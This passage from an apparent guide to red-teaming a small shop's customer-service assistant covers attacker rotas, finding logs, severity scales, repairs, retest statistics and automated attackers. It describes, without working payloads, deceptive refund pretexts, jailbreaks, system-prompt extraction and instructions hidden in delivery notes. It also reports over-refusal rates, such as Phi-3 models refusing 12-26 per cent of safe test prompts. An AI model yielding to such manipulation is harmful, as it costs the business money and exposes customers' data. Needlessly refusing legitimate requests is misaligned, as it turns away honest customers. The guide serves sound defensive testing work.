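Full rotation gives everyone every role, as in the table. It suits a small team whose members have similar skills and whose main worries are breaches of its own business rules. It is also the fairest arrangement, because nobody always has to attack a superior's work. However, people lose time getting used to a new role or harm, and they lose the most when their turns are far apart. With twelve people instead of six, each would defend only once in twelve weeks and would have forgotten much of what they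 knew about the prompt. A team of that size should keep a core group on the rota for a few months and then replace some of its members.

Partial rotation, which keeps some people in fixed roles, is probably the best choice for most product teams. The person in the fixed role is usually a specialist attacker, but in some teams only one developer may change the live prompt. That developer can defend every week while the others take turns attacking. Because the attackers still change, this keeps most of the benefit suggested by the usability studies and loses only the less certain benefit of having attackers who have defended. However, one person then makes all the repairs and hears every week that their work has failed, so another developer should learn the job and take over from time to time.

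A standing red team consists of people who attack and never defend. It suits a large company with many products, or harms that attackers need years of training to test for. Of the three arrangements, only this one can give attackers the independence the Japan AI Safety Institute asks for. Microsoft's AI Red Team works this way, and its members move from product to product, which gives them some of the variety that rotation gives a small team. Permanent attackers who test the same prompt every week would not have that variety, so they should at least swap the harms they test for.

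Standing teams are also the most exposed to the pressures described in the interviews, where red teams were usually smaller than the defending teams and had less say. A company that sets up a standing team needs to put senior people in it and have it report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date. If it can't do either, it would be better off with a partial rotation and an occasional outside test.

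The invented shop should start with the full rota, since testing for its top two harms needs no special training, and switch to partial rotation when it begins to test delivery notes. Its six people can't both form a standing red team and keep the assistant running. For the harm with the worst consequences, the disclosure of other customers' orders, they could pay an outside tester once or twice a year. If that tester quickly finds something all six colleagues have missed, the colleagues probably share a blind spot, and the shop should hire an outside tester more often.

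## Recording and ranking what is found

When the attacker and defender change every week, the person who repairs or retests a weakness may have missed the session where it was found, so the log has to be detailed enough for them to repeat the attack. Microsoft's planning guide suggests recording the date, the input, the output and a unique identifier if one is available. A team that also wants to rank, repair and retest its findings needs to record more.

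### The log's fields

The right-hand column shows a complete entry from the invented shop, written the day after its first session on late refunds. The letters match those in the rota.

| Field | Use | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | People can mention the weakness without describing the attack | F-001 |
| Date | Helps to trace which change introduced the weakness | 8 September 2026 |
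| Attacker | Someone to ask if the steps are unclear | C (E worked separately and didn't find it) |
| Prompt version | A colleague can test the same text | Version 12, with its checksum |
| Model version and settings | A repeat can fail because the model or temperature is different | The provider's dated version, temperature 0.7, live filters on |
| Full conversation | Gives the exact steps, and later becomes a regression test | Saved file with three customer messages and all tool requests. The customer disputes the date from which the 30 days run. |
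| Expected behaviour | Settles what counts as a failure | Refuse, because the customer bought the item 37 days ago |
| Actual behaviour | Shows what has to change | Counted from delivery, 28 days ago, and requested a full refund |
| Successes out of attempts | Shows how reliably the attack works | C 2 of 4, recorder B 1 of 2, script 21 of 50 |
| Harm | Links the finding to the ranked list of harms | Refund after the 30 days |
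| Severity | Sets the order of repairs | High |
| Owner | One person answers for the repair | A |
| Status | Shows which findings are still open | Confirmed, repair under way |
| Retest result | Evidence that the repair works | None yet |

This is a lot to fill in during a ten-minute write-up, and Microsoft warns against overwhelming testers with data collection. The test copy can automatically save the date, both versions, the settings and the conversation, leaving the attacker to describe the behaviour, count the successes and name the harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends sending manual attacks through a proxy, a program between the tester and the model that captures every input, and taking screenshots when an attack succeeds. In the shop, the stand-in refund tool provides better evidence than a screenshot because it logs the request itself.

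Testers are most likely to leave out the expected behaviour because it seems obvious, but in this example it wasn't. The system prompt allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, so the defender could have argued that the assistant was right. The product manager had to decide that they run from purchase before A could know what to repair.

When an attack succeeds, the institute also wants the report to note whether the system's operators detected it. If 20 late refunds could go through before anyone in the shop noticed, the team needs to add an alert as well as fix the flaw.

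### Failed attempts and time spent

Suppose an attacker tries 40 different wordings once each, and each works one time in 40. On average one will succeed, and it would appear in a log of successes alone as a trick that worked on its only try. The counts in F-001 therefore include only the repeats, not the chat in which C discovered the trick.

The recorder should also keep a short record of each session, listing the charter, the minutes of actual attack, each approach and the number of attempts at it, the best failed attempt, and the minute of the first success. E's record from the same session might show 35 minutes, three approaches, eleven attempts and no refund. The next attacker can then choose a different approach, or return to E's best attempt after a change of model. The minutes of actual attack matter because a session that finds nothing is weak evidence if the test copy was broken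 for half of it. The team will also need that figure and the minute of the first success to estimate how much its sessions miss.

Managers can't learn from even a careful log how often customers experience a problem. Microsoft advises teams to make clear in their reports that red-team examples don't measure how common a harm is.

### Generative Red Team 2

The best-documented test of flaw reporting for language models took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The year before, the AI Village, a group that runs AI events there, had held a contest to find single examples of bad behaviour. For the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, the organisers also wanted a process for writing and sharing bug reports (Fortune, 2024).

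*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the reviewers' side. Participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and replies. They had to find a flaw, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the organisers had stated in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor and paid a bounty if a report showed that the card had to change.

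Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's own account, puts the total at $7,850, paid to 48 people. Neither account gives the number of accepted reports. The top earner received nine bounties. If the other 47 people received at least one each and nobody shared a bounty, the panel paid for at least 56 reports, just over a quarter of those submitted.

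Most of the disagreement was about whether one success proves a flaw. Many participants came from conventional security, where a single working exploit is enough. In AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges argue that one success isn't enough for a model, because if a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. The panel most often rejected reports for giving only one example of a known kind of failure.

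After half a day, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for single prompts. They then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying the small bounty for them. The top earner disliked both the original standard and the later restriction, but McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

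In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes running 20 prompts 25 times each for one report. The reviewers still asked for more data before they paid the $500 bounty. He lost another bounty because he had left out the statistics and had no time to add them. He most wanted future events to provide a clear example of a good report.

Other disputes came from gaps in the model card. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a researcher at the Georgetown University policy centre recounts how he got OLMo to give legal advice, including summaries of laws that didn't exist. The card offered OLMo for general use and didn't mention legal advice. The panel asked him to expand his evidence from 8 prompts to 20, then added a warning to the card and awarded him the prize for the best single report.

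Even with a complete card, reviewers would have had to make judgement calls, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on what is legal or taboo in a particular culture. The panel also found that part of the weakness came from its own set-up, which a log naming only the model would not have shown. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. A fixed refusal would have been harder to jailbreak.

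### The burden on reviewers

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small peer review. The panel had 200 reports to handle, so it checked each one quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. It returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The panel also wrote standard replies for common faults, helped participants in person, and stopped accepting prompts in other languages because reviewers had trouble grading them. Observers from CSET (2024) saw the judges work nonstop through the weekend.

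The reporting software did not let participants label each reply as a failure or not. McGregor and colleagues consider such labeling the most valuable feature to add, and found that automatic scoring confused people more than it helped. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* later acknowledged that the findings from its first two events were in formats that vendors struggled to use at scale.

A small company can avoid much of this trouble. Its six colleagues know the rules, compete for no prize and produce perhaps two findings a week. They can accept a single success more readily than the panel could. One bad answer didn't contradict the refusal rates promised in OLMo's card, but the invented retailer's rule allows no late refunds at all. One late refund that a colleague can reproduce therefore breaks the rule, and the success rate affects only how serious the finding is. The shop's stand-in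 tool shows automatically whether an attack on refunds worked, but a person still has to read the reply to catch a misquoted policy.

### From entry to finding

Triage turns a raw entry into a task for someone. It fits into the write-up and debrief of an ordinary session and has four steps.

The recorder tries to reproduce each attack by following the written steps in a new chat. If the attack fails, the entry stays in the log as unconfirmed, and a script repeats the attack later because the model's answers vary. If the attack never works, the entry becomes a lead for another session and no fix is required.

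**The team should merge duplicate entries.** Two entries are duplicates if one repair would stop both attacks. For example, C might get a late refund by disputing the start date, and E might later get one by claiming a delay in the post. If both succeed because the refund tool never checks the purchase date, they exploit the same weakness. Attacks in quite different situations can also share a cause. In its analysis of a red-teaming competition, NIST found families of attacks that often worked across scenarios and models, possibly because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions. A merged entry should keep both conversations as separate regression tests. It should also keep both attackers' names so the team can measure how much the attackers' findings overlap. If a repair stops only one of the attacks, the team should split the entry again.

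The opposite mistake is to put several weaknesses into one entry. A participant in the DEF CON event did this and says in AI Village's *A series of firsts!* that they regretted it. A shared entry can't show that one weakness has been fixed while another is still open.

The three people present rate the severity of each finding on the written scale below. If the attacker and defender disagree, the recorder decides, because the attacker may want credit for the finding and the defender has to fix it.

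The defender becomes the owner of the finding. If the repair belongs to another team, the recorder names a person there as owner and checks that they have accepted it.

### A severity scale

The ranking of harms made before the first session relied on guesses about how much damage each harm would do and how easy it would be to cause. A finding replaces the guess about ease with evidence. The team can now also judge the weakness's reach, meaning how many orders it affects.

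| Score | Damage | Ease | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embarrassment or wasted time | Needs technical preparation, or works less than one time in twenty | No orders, or one rare kind |
| 2 | Loss of money | Needs a particular trick and some patience | Many orders, one attack at a time |
| 3 | Exposure of personal data, or payment to the wrong person | An ordinary customer could do it, perhaps by accident | Many orders from a single attack |

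The damage score sets a finding's starting level, where 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high. If the ease and reach scores add up to 5 or more, the finding moves up one level, so a high becomes critical. Findings never move down, so a disaster rates at least high even if it is rare.

Each level needs a set response, or the ratings won't affect what anyone does. In the shop, a critical finding means phoning the product manager at once and switching off the affected function. The owner of a high finding starts the repair that week. Medium findings go into the repair queue, and low ones are left until someone is changing that part of the assistant anyway.

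Three invented findings come out as follows:

| Finding (invented example) | Damage | Ease | Reach | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-001: late refund after a dispute about the start date | 2 | 3 | 2 | High |
| F-003: the order lookup shows any order to anyone who gives its number | 3 | 3 | 3 | Critical |
| F-009: the assistant reveals its system prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | Low |

The team first scored the disclosure of orders at 2 for ease. In F-003 that score rises to 3, because order numbers are sequential and anyone can type the next one. Reach is also scored at 3, because a script could work through thousands of order numbers.

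### Microsoft's bug bar

A bug bar is a table a company uses to rate how serious each type of security flaw is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning to supplement its general one. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a newer scale, and the company uses the current version to rate the reports it receives.

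In that version, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its result and by whether the victim has to do anything. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is critical if it needs no user action, and important, one level lower, if it needs a click or more. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. It doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

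The two scales agree fairly well on F-003 and F-009. Microsoft would treat an injection that exposed other customers' orders as critical. However, it might rate F-003 under its separate rules for online services, because a missing access check is a conventional flaw. The shop still logs the leaked system prompt, but rates it low. If the prompt contained a password, the damage score would go up.

F-001 shows why a company shouldn't adopt Microsoft's table unchanged. The customer harms the retailer but no other user, so neither of the top two ratings for prompt injection fits, yet this finding may cost the retailer the most money. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content such as hate speech. It decides only whether a report is in scope, taking context into account. A small team could treat offensive replies the same way, since deciding whether an insult scores 1 or 2 won't help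 anyone fix it.

It is worth borrowing the rule in Microsoft's bug bar for Windows that a weakness which combines with normal behaviour to cause something worse is rated by the worse result. The shop's charter treats a promise of a late refund as a lesser failure if there is no tool request. But if customer service always honours written promises, the promise costs as much as the refund and should have the same rating.

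### Who may read the log, and for how long

Until the repairs are finished, the log is a set of tested instructions for attacking the live assistant. Entries for repaired flaws can be dangerous too. NIST found that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so an old attack may still succeed on another company's assistant, or on the retailer's own if the retailer switches to a cheaper model.

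The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for strict security around red-team reports and for storing the records, with appropriate protection, for a period set by each organisation's policies. In the invented shop, the six colleagues can read everything. Managers receive the identifier, harm, severity and status, which is enough to decide on money and staff. The company's general task list should contain only a line such as "F-001, refund tool", with the steps kept in the restricted log. Nobody should paste an entry into an outside chatbot to have it summarised.

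If the weakness lies in the rented model, the provider needs the conversation to repair it, so the product manager should send that one entry through the provider's reporting channel. Whether to publish more widely is harder to judge, because, as McGregor and colleagues point out, disclosure helps other users of a model protect themselves but also gives attackers a guide before the repair is ready.

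The orders in the test copy are invented, but personal data can still get into the log. A customer may report a real incident, or a failed isolation check may let a real order through. The recorder should replace the details with invented ones as soon as the team has what it needs, and tell whoever is responsible for data protection. Because the log shows which colleague found what, the recorder can use letters instead of names. Disturbing conversations belong in a separate file with a warning, so nobody opens one by accident.

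The team could reasonably keep the attack steps for as long as the regression tests use them, because those tests protect against a weakness returning. It could delete other conversations a year after closing the entry and keep only the counts and the time spent. The year is arbitrary, but somebody should choose a date. Otherwise, the shop will accumulate an archive of attacks it doesn't need, which anyone with the password could copy.

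### Signs of a failing log

A useful log contains entries that colleagues can reproduce. Once a month, someone who missed the session can pick an open entry and follow its steps on the recorded versions. F-001 works about 42 per cent of the time, so the chance of five tries all failing is only 7 per cent. If all five fail, the entry probably lacks a step or a setting. When several entries fail this check, the write-up needs more time, or the test copy isn't saving what it should.

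If nearly every finding has a medium rating, people may be choosing the middle to avoid an argument. Two colleagues can re-rate the last ten findings from the written definitions, without seeing the old ratings, and then say which one they would fix first. If they pick one easily, the findings weren't equally serious. If they still rate nearly all of them medium, the team may be finding variations of a single harm, and the session charters need to change.

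Duplicates under new names are harder to spot, because attackers like to name an entry after their trick. "Birthday present" and "lost parcel" look like two weaknesses, even when both tricks exploit a refund tool that doesn't check dates. The team should name entries after the component and the missing safeguard, such as "refund tool: no date check", and search for that name before adding another. The worst duplicate is a repaired weakness that comes back and gets a new number, because the log then shows a successful repair and a new problem when the repair actually failed. The recorder should reopen the old entry instead.

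## Fixing a weakness and testing it again

The owner of a finding usually has five possible fixes: remove a tool or permission, add a check in ordinary code, filter what enters or leaves the model, reword the prompt, or change the model. It makes sense to consider them in that order, because the first two still work after an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, developer A has to fix the invented finding F-001, in which a customer got a refund 37 days after purchase by arguing that the 30-day limit ran from delivery.

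### Choosing a repair

The surest repair is to stop the assistant from issuing refunds at all. It could collect the details and pass them to customer service, where a person approves the payment. Then no message can make the assistant pay out money directly, but honest customers wait longer and two colleagues have more work. Removing part of a tool often causes less disruption. For example, the order lookup sends delivery notes to the model, although the assistant rarely needs them to decide on a return. If a developer removes that field, attackers can't hide instructions in it.

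If the assistant has to keep the refund tool, the tool can enforce the rule itself. A changes it to look up the purchase date in the order database and reject any order more than 30 days old. The tool must not take the date from the model, because a customer who can mislead the model about the 30-day limit can also get it to pass on a false date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a general form of this fix, in which a monitor outside the model checks every action before it runs, so the model doesn't need to recognise an attack or follow a security instruction.

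Such checks are limited by the information they receive. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that one system's automatically generated checks on tool calls have no access to the chat history, so they can't verify how the assistant arrived at a call. If the retailer requires customers to confirm a refund before the assistant issues it, a check on the order alone can't establish whether the customer agreed. The retailer could have customers confirm with a button instead of in the chat, because code can verify a click.

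A filter checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the customer. To stop F-001, an input filter would have to block arguments about delivery dates but let through honest questions about late parcels. Keyword lists are bad at this because an attacker can paraphrase. An output filter is more useful here, since the assistant may still promise a refund that the repaired tool then rejects. The filter could hold back any refund promise the tool hasn't approved.

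Rewording the prompt is the quickest repair. In five minutes, A can add a sentence saying that the 30 days run from the date of purchase, regardless of when the parcel arrived. F-001 needs this sentence anyway, because the old prompt was ambiguous and the assistant could have made the same mistake with an honest customer. But the model may still fail to apply the rule when a customer argues against it.

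In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM tested how much rewording helps. They built CRAFT, a group of language models that together play a dishonest customer. CRAFT reads the company's policy, plans a false story and leaves out any facts that would disqualify the request. The tests included 20 simulated airline cases, such as cancelling a ticket against the rules. An agent running on GPT-4o broke the rules in 70 per cent of single attempts. Within four attempts, CRAFT succeeded in 85 per cent of the cases.

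Nakash and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt on five models. One ranked the policy above anything the user wrote, one repeated the whole policy before every reply, and one repeated only the relevant passages. Repeating the relevant passages worked best, while the ranking did not reliably make the models put the policy first. Even with the best wording, CRAFT succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases within four attempts. With no extra defence, the average for the five models was 88 per cent.

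These results probably overstate the danger to the invented shop, because the airline's policy has many conditions and the shop's has one simple limit. A retail test used a similarly simple rule, that the agent must verify a customer's identity first. Within four attempts, CRAFT beat GPT-4o in only 6.7 per cent of cases, although it beat the weakest model in 46.7 per cent. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. Even so, a clear sentence in the prompt leaves some chance of a late refund, which a correct date check in the tool would eliminate.

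A verifier outside the agent may also help where a simple code check isn't enough. *PolicyGuide* (2026) presents one that turns a policy into a map of required steps and tracks the conversation's progress through them. The paper reports that it withstood CRAFT's attacks, but the developers were testing their own system.

Rewording also takes more work than it seems to, because any change to the prompt's meaning requires regression tests and a session before release. Every added sentence can affect requests unrelated to the finding. If each defender adds a sentence for each finding, the one-page prompt will be several pages long within a year, and some of the sentences will contradict one another. Before adding a sentence, a defender should try to remove or correct an existing one.

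Changing the model is the last fix to try because it affects everything the assistant does. In the airline tests, CRAFT's success rate on a single attempt ranged from 54 per cent against one model to 80 per cent against another, so the choice of model matters, but none was safe. The team would also have to look for the new model's weaknesses, which the team's old attacks would probably miss. Changing the model makes sense if the same weakness keeps returning and no tool or code check can contain it. For F-001, A should add the date check and correct the sentence.

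### How many clean repeats are enough

C, who found the weakness, runs the retest with a script, because nobody should test their own fix. The stand-in refund tool also needs the new date check, or the test copy will keep issuing refunds that the live assistant would refuse.

One clean reply is weak evidence that a repair worked. If an attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time before the repair, and the repair did nothing, a single retest would still come out clean four times in five. For an attack that succeeds at a rate r, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 20 per cent, this chance first falls below 5 per cent with 14 retests (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044).

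| Success rate before the repair | Clean repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 42% (F-001) | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The success rate before the repair is an estimate. The script got a late refund in 21 of 50 attempts at F-001, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 28 per cent, and C would then need ten clean repeats. A rate based on two successes in six attempts would be far less certain, so the script is worth running before the repair as well as after it.

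Passing this test shows that the old rate has fallen, but the attack may still work sometimes. An attack that now succeeds 15 per cent of the time would fail in all 14 repeats about one time in ten. The rule of three gives an estimate of the remaining risk. After n trials in which the attack never works, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit is about 3 per cent after 100 clean trials and about 1 per cent after 300. If the rate were 3 per cent, 30 attempts by customers would have a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one late refund.

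A repair in code is also easier to test. The developers can test the date check directly with orders placed 29, 30 and 31 days ago and one with no recorded date. The check gives the same answer each time, so they need to run each test only once. They can then use the repeated conversations to measure how often the assistant still promises a late refund, which is the lesser failure.

The retest has to use the same procedure as the original test, including the temperature, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the figures don't measure the same thing. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per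 cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If C tried an attack several times before the repair and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, but tried it only once afterwards, the success rate would seem to fall even if the repair had done nothing.

### Testing reworded attacks

A fix can block the exact message in the log without removing the weakness, especially if the defender only reworded the prompt. For example, adding a sentence about delivery dates to the prompt may not stop a customer who claims to have been in hospital. NIST warns that red teaming can reveal other weaknesses in new systems that already handle known attacks.

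The IBM experiments suggest that variants of F-001 should change the excuse, the facts that the customer mentions and the number of times they ask. In successful conversations, the customer invented circumstances, left out damaging facts, or repeated the request after a refusal. Adding a stock jailbreak to the same message is less useful. A well-known one did worse than all of those tactics, succeeding in 35 per cent of single attempts, compared with 42.5 per cent for a simulated customer who asked without any planned deception.

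In the invented shop, C could write ten variants and show A five of them during the repair. C keeps the other five hidden until the retest so that A can't tailor the wording to them. The script then sends each variant ten times. If all 100 trials are clean, the variants' average success rate is probably below 3 per cent. A single variant could still work up to 26 per cent of the time, because ten trials are too few to rule that out. C should run more trials of the excuses customers are most likely to use.

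### Deciding whether a reply is a failure

Somebody has to read the replies to catch a misquoted policy, and few people want to read several hundred. Teams usually have another language model judge them instead, but the result can depend heavily on the judge.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sent unchanged requests to a model several times. A check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 per cent. The rate was 50 per cent when a language model evaluated the answers, and an estimated 42 per cent in an informal manual review. A team using the refusal check would have counted many useless answers as dangerous.

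A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) compared two rules for counting an attack as successful, one requiring a single harmful verdict and the other requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, its verdicts stopped varying and the drop disappeared. The exact figures are uncertain because some of the test sets contained only ten prompts, but setting a judge's temperature to zero adds no expense.

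A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) recommends testing a judge on the task before using it. In the shop, two colleagues could mark 50 replies by hand, including some known failures, and compare their marks with the judge's. In a retest, missed failures are worse than false alarms. If the judge passes 100 replies but misses half of all failures, the true failure rate could be up to 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a judge that misses none. People should therefore read every reply the judge marks as a failure, and a sample of those it passes.

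### Microsoft's Phi-3 cycle

A company that trains its own models can repair the model itself. Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of small models it released in 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

1. The developers collected examples of safe behaviour.
2. They trained the model on these, mixed with ordinary examples.
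3. They measured several versions on safety and quality benchmarks and chose the most promising.
4. A separate red team attacked the chosen versions.
5. The developers used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what the next examples should cover.

The red team played two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other used known jailbreaks, disguised text or gradually escalating requests. Software generated many of the attacks and scored the replies. The red team then checked the scores by hand and corrected any errors.

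Microsoft repeated the cycle "multiple times" but did not publish the number of rounds. On prompts from its red team, the models produced on average 75 per cent less harmful content after the rounds than before. That is a large improvement, but Microsoft did not compare it with a single round that used the same amount of training, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributed. The red team's prompts were also a favourable test, because the developers had made some of the training examples to address risks that the red team had reported. Haider and colleagues say that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round typically can. They were in a good position to judge, but they give no figures to support this.

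The repaired models still had weaknesses. The red team later attacked Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the family, in four languages. The model resisted common jailbreaks, but it produced harmful content in all four languages when the red team spread a role-play over several messages.

The three final Phi-3 models also refused between 12 and 26 per cent of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark designed to reveal excessive caution. Of the three, Phi-3-small refused the largest share of harmful prompts (96.5 per cent) and also of safe ones (26.4 per cent). Llama 3, a rival model, refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but far fewer safe ones (2.4 per cent compared with 12.4 per cent). Better protection therefore doesn't always require more false refusals.

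### Testing legitimate requests

A small team can easily overlook false refusals, because its sessions reward people for getting the assistant to agree to requests. Most customers are honest. Suppose the invented shop receives 1,000 legitimate return requests a month and five attempts to get a late refund. A repair that stops all five but wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the legitimate requests turns away 20 customers.

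The two people in customer service can collect 200 legitimate requests from past chats and replace the names and orders with invented ones. About half should be routine, and the rest should resemble the attacks. For F-001, the requests that resemble attacks might come from a customer who complains about a late parcel on day 25, one who returns something on day 30, and one who is angry but entitled to a refund. The script sends all 200 requests to the assistant before and after the repair.

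If the assistant wrongly refuses two requests before the repair and three afterwards, the difference could easily be chance. Ten refusals afterwards would be hard to explain by chance, and the team should revise the repair. Smaller test sets provide weaker evidence. Even if a team tests 56 legitimate requests and the assistant refuses none, it could still wrongly refuse up to 5 per cent of such requests in use.

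Fixes in code can also cause false refusals. If the retailer adds the Christmas exception to the prompt but nobody updates the date check, the assistant will promise those refunds and the tool will reject them. Whoever changes a rule needs to know everywhere it is enforced. The 200 requests should include each exception, so that the test catches a missing update before release.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

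Once the repair passes, the finding becomes a regression test. The log for F-001 already contains most of what the test needs, including the conversation, the settings and the expected behaviour. C saves the customer's messages, the dummy order, the variants, and a rule for passing or failing. The test fails if the tool approves a refund, and promising a refund without approving one counts as a lesser failure.

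C should first run the test on version 12 of the prompt with the old refund tool, where the attack is known to work. If the test passes there, the test is faulty, perhaps because the dummy order has become so old that even the unrepaired assistant refuses to refund it. The script should therefore create a new order each time it runs, with a purchase date 37 days earlier and a delivery date 28 days earlier.

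Replaying a conversation is harder than replaying a single message, because the assistant may reply differently and the customer's next line may no longer make sense. The simplest solution replays the recorded conversation up to the customer's last message, including the assistant's old replies, and tests only the final answer. This is quick, but it can miss a fix or a new weakness that would have appeared in the assistant's earlier replies. A language model playing the customer can adapt to each reply, as in the IBM tests, but its behaviour varies between runs. The shop could use the recording after every change and the simulated customer before switching models.

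Repeating a test more times makes it more likely to catch a rare failure. If F-001 came back at its old rate of 42 per cent, six repeats would catch it 96 per cent of the time, but at a rate of 5 per cent even 14 repeats would miss it about half the time. The shop could run 14 repeats of each finding after every change and 100 before a new model goes live.

After the retest, the last field of F-001 might read: "Prompt version 13, date check in refund tool. Original attack: 0 refunds in 100 attempts, 2 promises of a refund. Ten variants: 0 refunds in 100 attempts, 3 promises. Legitimate requests: 3 of 200 refused, compared with 2 of 200 before the repair." The recorder can then close the finding and log the promises as a separate finding, since an output filter would fix them.

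If a test fails later, the recorder reopens the old finding. A defender whose findings often reopen is probably relying too much on rewording the prompt, and the next repair should be in the tool or in code. Tests that have passed for months cover only old attacks, so the team still needs people or an automated attacker to find new ones.

### Automated attacks between sessions

An automated attacker can run overnight on the test copy, within a spending limit. Some tools apply ready-made disguises to a set of harmful requests. Others use a language model to rewrite the attack based on each reply.

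Ready-made tools test for general harms much better than for breaches of a company's own rules. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent scans an application, scores its replies and reports the attack success rate. In July 2025, it covered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, so it would not have tested whether an application followed a returns policy. Microsoft recommends running scans during design and development and before release, with human experts analysing the risks the tool finds.

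*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that a red-teaming tool completed 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. An operator described what to test in ordinary language, and the tool chose and ran the attacks without anyone having to write code. All three authors work for Dreadnode, a company that sells such a tool.

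Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85 per cent, but their own results list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5 per cent), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85 per cent matches the tool's 573 "findings", at least 152 of which must also be listed as refusals. They acknowledge that automatic scorers make mistakes, and the tool lets people correct them. They did not compare the tool's choice of attacks with an expert's. The case study therefore shows that the tool is fast, but not that it finds what a good attacker would.

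A tool that learns from its successes can also become repetitive. In three runs, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* trained one model to attack and another to defend, and rewarded the attacker only for success. As mentioned earlier, variety fell by 37 to 39 per cent by round 12, meaning that attacks on the same target differed that much less in meaning and wording. Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent. A team that followed only the success rate would have thought the attacker was steadily improving and missed the loss of variety.

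The narrowing was gradual, and variety initially rose in two of the runs. None of the runs met the study's criterion for a loss of variety at round 4 or round 8. Part of the measured loss came from the attacks getting longer, and after adjusting for length, the loss was 28 to 32 per cent. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14 per cent of successes in the early training rounds to 63 per cent in the last ones. The experiment used small open models and single messages, and it ended earlier than planned, so the percentages won't carry over to other tools. The cause probably applies to them too, because any attacker that gets credit only for success has a reason to repeat what works.

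Many practitioners are wary of automation simply because it doesn't fit their work. Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 red teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Those interviews date from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have become easier to use since. But someone still has to specify that the retailer counts the 30 days from purchase. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that automation broadens coverage but lacks the understanding of context needed to identify real harms.

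The invented shop could divide the work like this:

| Task (invented example) | Tool | People |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting a repair | Repeats the attack and its variants | Write the variants and read doubtful replies |
| Regression tests | Replays every finding after a change | Investigate failures |
| Switching models | Tries known jailbreaks on the new model | Attack the two top-ranked harms |
| Finding new weaknesses | Searches overnight for ways to cause a named harm | Choose the harm and try ideas that depend on knowing the customers |
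| Severity and repairs | Supplies success rates | Decide what to fix and how |

After an overnight search, a developer should merge duplicate successes, because two hundred of them may come from one missing date check. If most of the successes use the same approach, the developer can restart the search tool from its original state and tell it to avoid that approach. The best failed attempts are worth giving to the next human attacker, who may see what the tool missed.

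## Judging how much the sessions miss

A session may find nothing because the prompt is strong or because the attackers were weak. Tests of Meta's language model Llama 2 show the risk of assuming the prompt is strong. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues tested the smallest chat version on a standard set of provocative prompts and measured no toxic replies. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an automated attacker running on a far smaller model then found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the same version.

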